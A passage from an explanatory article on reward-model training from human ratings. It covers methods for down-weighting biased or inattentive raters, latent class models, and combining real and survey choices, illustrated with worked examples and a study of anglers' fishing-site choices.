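3. The reward model learns from all the choices, but those with a low $\beta$ have little influence.
4. An AI model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The formula in the second step is

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D_i)}}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $\beta$ falls around it. On their larger dataset, Horter and colleagues used $\theta = 0.4$ and $k = 30$. A choice with a 30% probability of bias then gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one with a 50% probability gets 0.05. In practice, this comes close to deleting every choice above the threshold.

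They tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases. A famous question of this type describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second description, although it can't be more likely than the first.

The researchers simulated the ratings in this study instead of collecting them from people. They set how often the biased answer would beat the correct one. The table shows how often the trained models answered correctly on the larger dataset. Before this training, the model answered 42.4% correctly.

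| Simulated choices for the correct and the biased answer | Ordinary training | Training with adjusted $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 and 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 and 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Lowering $\beta$ for every choice does not help, because it rescales all the scores and the biased answer still scores higher. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all failed. With three biased choices for every correct one, the correct answer scores higher only if its $\beta$ is more than three times that of the biased choices. Values of 0.95 and 0.05 easily meet this condition. If the judge is less sure and gives probabilities of 38% and 42%, the values are 0.65 and 0.35, and the biased answer scores higher.

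The method therefore depends on how well the judge recognises each kind of bias. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

When one answer is correct and the other is biased, a judge that can identify the biased answer has also identified the correct one, so the method may do little more than replace the raters' opinions with the judge's. Horter and colleagues compared it with fixed and random values of $\beta$, but not with training on the judge's own choices. That comparison would have shown whether the simulated ratings added anything.

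It is also unclear how well the approach would work for long or confident answers. The Linda question has a right answer, but a preference for a longer reply may be reasonable. An AI judge that also favours long answers would probably not mark that preference as a bias.

### Raters who ignore accuracy

A latent class model, which economists use to infer ignored attributes, relies on the raters' own choices instead of a judge. Suppose every pair contains one accurate and one inaccurate answer, and one of the two is 100 words longer. The accurate answer is the longer one in half of the pairs.

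Sixty percent of the raters give accuracy a weight of 2 and an extra 100 words a weight of 0.5. The other 40% ignore accuracy and give length the same weight. In Xing's terms, length is a default that everyone shares, and the second group pays no attention to accuracy. The table shows how often each group picks the accurate answer.

| Pair | Attentive raters | Raters who ignore accuracy | All raters |
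|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer is longer | 92% | 62% | 80.3% |
| Accurate answer is shorter | 82% | 38% | 64.2% |

A developer who fits one logit model to everyone looks for an accuracy weight $a$ and a length weight $l$ that reproduce the last column:

$$a + l = \ln\frac{0.803}{0.197} \approx 1.41, \qquad a - l = \ln\frac{0.642}{0.358} \approx 0.58$$

The solution gives weights of about 1.00 for accuracy and 0.41 for length. Length now seems to count for about two fifths as much as accuracy, compared with a quarter among the attentive raters, because the weight on accuracy has halved while the weight on length has fallen by less than a fifth. Nobody in either group likes length more than the attentive raters do.

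This can change which answer the reward model scores higher. Given a short accurate answer and an inaccurate one that is 300 words longer, attentive raters would pick the accurate answer 62% of the time, but the pooled model predicts 44%. That is a good prediction for the whole group, which would pick it 45% of the time, but a developer who wants accurate answers would be training on the wrong preference.

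To separate the groups, the developer needs several choices from each rater, as in surveys, and needs to know which choices came from the same rater. Even if the developer already knows the weights and the size of each group, seeing a rater choose the accurate answer in one pair where it is shorter raises the probability that the rater is attentive only from 60% to 76%. After ten such pairs, there is a 98% probability that a rater who chose the accurate answer eight times is attentive, and a 98% probability that one who chose it four times ignores accuracy.

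Finally, someone has to measure how accurate the answers are. The attentive raters choose the longer answer 55% of the time and the others 62% of the time, so a developer who records only length would need a very large number of choices to tell the two groups apart. Experts could check a sample of pairs, which would cost less than checking the whole dataset, and the developer could show those pairs to every rater.

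Neither Xing nor Horter and colleagues fitted groups like these to real raters. In such a fit, a class with a weight of zero can also absorb people who care only a little about the attribute, as described in the section on inferring ignored attributes. A rater may also try to judge accuracy but fail because she doesn't know enough. Her choices would look the same as those of someone who never tried, but paying her to spend more time would not help.

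### Combining real choices with survey answers

Economists often combine survey answers with records of what people chose in real life. Real choices have consequences, but the records may contain little information about the separate effects of attributes that always change together. A survey can vary these attributes independently, but respondents don't have to pay for what they choose. In 1990, Ben-Akiva and Morikawa published a method for estimating travel demand from several data sources.

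The usual joint model gives both sources the same weights but lets their scale parameters differ. The researcher sets the scale parameter to 1 for the real choices and estimates it for the survey. In 1993, Swait and Louviere examined the role of this parameter in comparing logit models.

Suppose passengers' real choices give the usual bus weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per euro. If careless answers halve both weights in a survey, a scale parameter of 0.5 reconciles the two sources exactly. *Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities*, an early study of recreation sites, compared real and hypothetical choices by the same people. When the researchers analysed the two sources separately, people seemed to have different preferences in each, but a difference in scale alone can create that impression.

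Now suppose that some survey respondents ignore the fare, and the survey weights are −0.1 for time and −0.25 for fare. The time weights match with a scale parameter of 1, but the fare weights match with 0.5. No single value works for both, because only the fare weight has shrunk.

If a researcher still imposes common weights, the joint estimate falls between the estimates from the two sources. An hour is worth €12 in the real choices and €24 in the survey, so the joint estimate is about €17 if the sources count equally. If the survey contributes eight choices for every real one, as in the fishing study below, the joint estimate will probably be closer to €24.

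The same thing happens if a developer combines ratings from experts and crowdworkers. Suppose the experts all have the attentive raters' weights of 2 for accuracy and 0.5 for length, and the crowd is the mixed group, with weights of 1.00 and 0.41. Matching the experts' accuracy weight then requires a scale parameter of 0.50 for the crowd, while matching their length weight requires 0.83. A lower scale for the crowd's ratings would account for careless clicking, but not for raters who ignore accuracy.

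A researcher can test for this problem by fitting the model twice, once with common weights and once with separate weights for each source. If separate weights fit much better, even when the common-weights model lets the scale differ between sources, then the weights differ between sources and not only the randomness of the answers. The test doesn't show why the weights differ. People may have ignored an attribute in one source, or the two groups may want different things.

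### Real and imagined fishing trips

Hindsley, Landry and colleagues (2021) applied a joint model to 1,928 anglers who fished from private boats off the southeastern United States. Their paper, *Joint Estimation of Revealed Preference Site Selection and Stated Preference Choice Experiment*, is the working-paper version of the 2023 fishing study mentioned in the section on biased weights.

Each angler provided one real choice of where to fish, from up to 19 coastal counties within 150 miles of home, and up to eight survey choices, each between two trips and staying at home. The joint model used the same weights for catching fish in both sources but let the scale and the cost weight differ.

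The cost weight was −0.064 in the real choices and −0.014 in the survey, a 4.6-fold difference. Forcing the two weights to be equal lowered the log-likelihood by 731, even though the model still allowed the sources to have different scales. As in the bus example, a scale parameter could not correct a change in one weight.

The researchers then fitted a two-class model to the survey answers, with one class ignoring cost. The model assigned 79% of anglers to that class. The researchers set the survey cost weight to zero for everyone who was more likely than not to belong to it, and re-estimated the joint model. The survey cost weight rose in size to −0.040, while the weight from real choices stayed almost the same at −0.063. The gap fell to a factor of 1.6, and forcing the weights to be equal now lowered the log-likelihood by only 86 points.

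The table shows what the two cost weights imply for the value of catching and keeping one more fish.

| Fish | Real cost weight, before | Survey cost weight, before | Real cost weight, after | Survey cost weight, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouper | $15.48 | $73.37 | $10.76 | $17.23 |
| Red snapper | $11.17 | $52.91 | $7.96 | $12.74 |
| King mackerel | $17.42 | $82.56 | $12.38 | $19.82 |

The values based on real costs also fell, because the correction lowered the weights on fish, which the two sources share.

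The agreement is narrower than it looks from these figures. The real trips provide little information about how people value fish, because the expected number of fish kept per trip averaged only 0.02 to 0.05 for each species. The weights on fish therefore come almost entirely from the survey, and the comparison effectively tests only the cost weight. From the real choices alone, the value of a grouper could be anywhere from −$18 to $26.

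The 79% is probably too high, for the reason given earlier about people who care only a little. The model also used the same survey answers to identify the anglers who ignored cost and to estimate how much weight the rest gave it. Setting aside the people who responded least to cost raises the average response of those who remain, so some of the narrowing would have happened even if nobody had ignored cost.

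The real cost weight is also an imperfect standard, because the researchers calculated each trip's cost mainly from distance and left out the value of travel time. An angler who avoids distant sites to save time will therefore seem more sensitive to money than he is. This could explain some of the remaining gap.

Even so, a difference of this size can affect policy. Hindsley and colleagues also calculated how to divide fishing quotas between anglers and commercial boats. Joint estimates that did not allow for ignored costs would have justified raising anglers' share of red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico from 49% to 91%, and estimates from the survey alone would have justified giving them all of it. The researchers say that allowing for ignored costs would lower anglers' share, and that the exercise is only an illustration.

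Researchers can also rely on what people say they ignored. *Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Models for Artificial Reef Siting* does this for divers in the Florida Keys, who chose between sunken ships and reported what they had ignored in each task.

### What should an ignored attribute count for?

After finding out who ignored an attribute, the researcher still has to choose how much weight the attribute gets for those people before describing everyone with one shared preference function. The researcher can set that weight to zero, set it to the same value as for people who considered the attribute, or treat it as unknown.

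In the example with raters, 40% ignored accuracy. The table shows how the choice affects the average weight on accuracy, and which answer then scores higher, a short accurate one or an inaccurate one that is 300 words longer. The weight on length is 0.5 per 100 words throughout.

| Weight on accuracy for raters who ignored it | Average weight on accuracy | Answer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
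| Zero | 1.2 | Inaccurate, by 0.3 |
| Same as attentive raters | 2 | Accurate, by 0.5 |
| Unknown, between zero and 2 | 1.2 to 2 | Could be either |

The argument for setting an ignored attribute's weight to zero is that it takes people's choices at face value. If a person really doesn't care about the attribute, a researcher who gives them someone else's weight invents a preference for them. Zero is also right for forecasting if people will ignore the attribute in real life too.

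But a weight of zero is a poor choice when the attribute matters to people who did not look at it. A false claim about a drug can harm a patient whether or not the rater noticed it.

A developer who simply pools all the ratings comes close to choosing zero without meaning to. In the pooled model, length counts for about two fifths as much as accuracy, almost exactly as in the top row of the table.

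Using the attentive people's weight makes sense if the others skipped the attribute only to save effort and would have cared about it as much had they looked. This is easier to defend for raters than for survey respondents. A company that asks raters to judge accuracy wants to know which answer is accurate, not how much each rater cares about accuracy, whereas a survey about a new park is supposed to find out what the respondents want.

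This approach may give an attribute too much weight for the people who skipped it, because people who care less about an attribute are probably more likely to skip it. It can also be paternalistic. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk when an AI judge overrules what people chose, and defend their method by limiting it to biases that psychologists have documented over many years. It isn't clear that raters' preference for long answers is one of those biases.

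Economists sometimes use the attentive people's weight without saying that doing so involves an assumption. In their 2026 review, Hindsley and colleagues write that people who ignore an attribute place no value on it, but the willingness to pay they report for Sarasota Bay comes only from the weights of the class of respondents who considered every attribute. Anyone who multiplies that figure by the size of the whole population assumes that the people who ignored attributes would pay the same.

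Treating the weight as unknown avoids both assumptions, but produces a range instead of a single number. Xing suggests calculating such ranges as a next step for reward learning. Sometimes the whole range leads to the same decision, so the missing weight doesn't matter. In the example it does matter, because the accurate answer scores higher only if the raters who ignored accuracy would give accuracy an average weight above 0.75 after checking it properly.

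A developer could find out by giving some of these raters more time, pointing out the claims that need checking, and asking them to compare the answers again. If they then choose accurate answers about as often as the attentive raters do, the higher weight is reasonable. If they see the errors and still prefer the longer answers, a weight near zero better describes what they want. The developer would then have to decide whether to train the AI model on that preference.
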